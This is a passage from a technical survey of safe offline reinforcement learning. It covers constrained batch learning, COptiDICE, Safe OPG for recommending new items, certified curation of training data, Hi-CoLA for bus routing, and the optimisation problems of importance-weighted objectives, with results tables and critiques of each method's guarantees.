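and raise the multiplier $\lambda$ whenever the estimated cost $C(\pi)$ is too high. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) do this with logged data in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They fit one function to predict future reward and cost for training, and another to estimate each policy's cost. The algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies from all its rounds. They tested it on a grid world and a car-racing simulation with limits on braking and on the distance from the centre of the lane.

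Their theorem shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true cost is at most $c$ plus an error term that shrinks with more data and more rounds. The error term also depends on how well the log covers the policies and how well the chosen functions fit, and the operator knows neither. The theorem therefore explains why the method works, but the operator can't use it to calculate a bound to compare with the limit.

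*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) learns situation–action weights for the best policy that satisfies the cost limit. For caution, it applies the limit to an upper estimate of the cost instead of the best estimate. The upper estimate is the highest cost from reweighting the data within a set distance of the original weights. The user chooses that distance as a tuning parameter, so the method gives no finite-sample bound on the returned policy's cost at a stated probability.

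*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) later compared COptiDICE with other methods on 15 simulated robot tasks, each with a limit on average cost. COptiDICE stayed within the limit on only two, although it had access to the cost of every recorded step. After using either method, the operator can convert cost into a return and run a held-out test.

### Safe OPG: recommending new items

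A recommender system regularly adds new items that its old policy has never shown. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, want to recommend such items without letting the policy's value fall much below that of the old policy. Their method, Safe OPG, divides the log of a single behaviour policy into two parts. It trains on the first part and adds $\lambda$ times the penalty term

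$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i),$$

which rewards the policy for repeating logged actions that succeeded. After every training step, it computes the truncated lower bound of Thomas and colleagues on the second part. If the bound is below the threshold, it increases $\lambda$, and otherwise it decreases $\lambda$.

One test used Wiki10-31K, a set of documents with topic labels, converted into a contextual bandit with 10,000 actions. The old policy could take 8,000 of them. The safety threshold was 95% of the old policy's value. The table shows results over 30 runs for an old policy of medium quality.

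| Method | Runs below the threshold | Value relative to the old policy | Share of new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on predicted rewards | 30 of 30 | 0.67 | 12% |
| The same with conservative predictions | 30 of 30 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Old policy 95% of the time, random new action 5% | 0 of 30 | 0.98 | 5% |
| Safe OPG | 0 of 30 | 1.10 | 3% |
| Safe OPG over five deployments | 0 of 30 | 1.01 | 7% |

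The conservative predictions come from a popular penalty that lowers estimates for uncertain actions. Here the penalty barely improved safety, which shows why a penalty does not replace a test. Following the old policy 95% of the time meets the threshold without any data, because rewards are never negative. Safe OPG achieved higher value but chose fewer new actions, which is expected because the bound assumes that actions missing from the log always fail.

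To allow more new actions, Kiyohara and colleagues spread the change over several deployments. The average value across all deployments, rather than each policy's own value, then has to stay above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.55 and the first policy earned 0.64, the second needs a lower bound of only 0.46. The method uses the average of past rewards as the value of earlier deployments, without allowing for sampling error. When the old policy was nearly optimal, the version with five deployments fell below the threshold in 2 of 30 runs.

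Safe OPG's certificate comes from the logs alone, while the version with several deployments also uses results from running the policies. The trained policy depends on the second part of the log because each step adjusts $\lambda$ according to the bound on that part, although Kiyohara and colleagues describe the policy as independent of it. This dependence comes only through the single number $\lambda$ and may be small, and the experiments show no sign of harm. For the stated guarantee to hold, the operator would need to keep a third part of the log for one final test.

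### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming certify the data that a policy learns from instead of the policy itself. Their method is for settings where nobody can write down a cost function, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole trajectory exceeded the cost limit. They train a neural network on the clip comparisons to score situations. They then rank trajectories by average score, keep the best ones and train a policy to imitate them.

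The certificate is meant to show, with $\delta=0.1$, that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe. It uses safety labels for 200 trajectories drawn at random from the log. The method first tests the top 15% of the ranking, which contains about 30 of the labelled trajectories. If 25% of that selection were unsafe, four or fewer of the 30 would be unsafe in about 10% of draws, so the selection passes if roughly four or fewer are unsafe. The method then tests larger selections in a fixed order until one fails, and certifies the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed, $\delta$ does not have to be divided among the tests.

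The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, the same number as policies trained to imitate only truly safe trajectories. The method issued a certificate on four tasks and used a cautious selection without a certificate on the other 11. Over repeated draws of the labels, it issued a false certificate in at most 7.8% of draws on any task. But on one task where it issued certificates in less than 1% of draws, all of them were false. Delta limits neither the share of issued certificates that are false nor the share of approved policies that are unsafe.

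Safe data also does not guarantee a safe policy. In a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59, well above the limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore also bound each policy's cost by running it in the simulator, which confirmed that the policy was within the limit on ten of the 15 tasks. The certificate for the data requires only the logs and the 200 labels, not action probabilities, so the trajectories can come from any number of unknown policies. In the experiments, all the labels and comparisons came from the benchmark's cost function, so the method has not yet been tried with human judgements.

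### Hi-CoLA: learning to predict the bound

In *Hi-CoLA*, Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) train a policy for buses that can leave their fixed route to pick up passengers. They want to maximise the lower bound, but the truncated bound is slow to compute. It is also difficult to improve step by step, because small changes to the policy don't affect the contribution of a weighted return that is above the truncation limit.

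The algorithm creates many slightly altered versions of the current policy and computes a 90% lower bound for each from the same log. A neural network learns to predict the bound from a policy's parameters, and the algorithm adjusts those parameters to raise the predicted bound until the policy is a set distance from the current one. The new policy then replaces the current one and collects data for the next cycle.

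In a simulation, Hi-CoLA raised the average number of passengers per hour in the worst 5% of cases by 11.3%. Three training methods without a lower bound raised it by 5.1% to 8.6%, and Daedalus raised it by 0.8%. Hi-CoLA achieved almost the same gain when the initial policy left the route at random. These figures come from running the policies in the simulator. The lower bound applies to average performance, not to the worst cases.

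Kang and colleagues describe the improvements as certified, but they don't report a held-out test. The network learns the random errors in the computed bounds, so searching for the policy with the highest prediction favors policies whose bounds are too high by chance. Part of the advantage over Daedalus may therefore come from leaving out the test.

| Method | What the certificate covers | Source of the certificate | Several behaviour policies |
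|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | The policy's value | Logs alone | Yes |
| Safe OPG | The policy's value, if a separate final test is added | Logs alone | No |
| Certified safety curation | Share of unsafe training data | Logs and 200 labels | Yes |
| Hi-CoLA | Nothing without a held-out test | Logs alone (predicted bound) | No, one per cycle |

### When the training objective is hard to optimise

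A good estimate or bound can still be a poor training objective. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, argue that with very many actions, the difficulty of optimising importance-weighted objectives matters more than their statistical accuracy. They criticise these objectives in general, including versions that shrink large weights, not lower bounds specifically.

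Suppose only one of $K$ actions earns a reward of 1, and the policy takes it with probability $p$. In the usual parametrisation, each action has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The policy's value is $p$, and its slope with respect to the rewarded action's score is $p(1-p)$. If training starts with equal probabilities, this slope is about $1/K$, so the policy hardly changes at first when $K$ is large. Aouali and Sakhi prove that $1/p$ can fall by at most 4.5 per step for step sizes up to 1. With a million actions, the policy therefore needs more than 220,000 steps before it takes the rewarded action 10% of the time. They also show that the number of local maxima, where training can get stuck, can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

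The slope of $\log p$ with respect to the action's score is $1-p$, which is close to 1 at the start of training. Aouali and Sakhi therefore recommend maximising a weighted average of $\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ over the logged data. If the scores are linear in the parameters, this objective has no local maxima other than the best solution.

They compared both kinds of objective on recommendation data with 60,000, 200,000 and one million actions. The importance-weighted objectives were very sensitive to the batch size and learning rate, and small changes to these sometimes made them fail completely. The logarithmic objectives worked in all settings and produced better policies on all three data sets, although they are very inaccurate as estimates of value. Two of the importance-weighted methods had the same theoretical optimum, but the one that searched over groups of actions did much better than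 the one that searched over single actions. This is good evidence that optimisation was the problem, at least with so many actions.

Cautious objectives can also keep the trained policy too close to the old one. A common safeguard sets a minimum for the old policy's action probabilities when computing the weights, and raises any smaller probability to that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.01, and the old policy took an action only once in 1,000 cases, though it succeeds 90% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the objective scores this action at 0.09 and ranks it below a frequently taken action that succeeds 30% of the time.

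Logarithmic objectives can have the same problem. If each record's weight is its reward, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to the old policy's probability times the action's expected reward. Starting from policy 1 in the running example, training would raise the probability of B only from 0.10 to 0.16, and the value from 0.43 to 0.45. Safe OPG's penalty term has this form, which helps explain why the method stays close to the old policy. Dividing the reward by the old policy's probability removes this bias toward the old policy, except for very rare actions. The operator can then deploy the most probable action, which is B.

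Aouali and Sakhi note that their preferred objectives cannot be used to evaluate policies or choose between them. Their finding is also not an argument against pessimism in training. Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), repeats the criticism in one chapter and develops pessimistic training objectives with confidence bounds in the next. The held-out test doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so the operator can train with whichever objective produces the best candidates and keep the lower bound for the test.

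The operator still needs a candidate that can be certified from the logged data. Suppose a trained policy always picks one item that the old policy showed once in 1,000 cases. A test set of 100,000 records contains about 100 that match the policy's choice, each with a weight of 1,000. If 50 of them are successes, the estimated value is 0.50, but logarithmic smoothing gives a lower bound of about 0.35 at best. If the threshold is above that bound, the operator can mix the candidate with the old policy, as Thomas and colleagues do, and use the search set to find the mixture most likely to pass.
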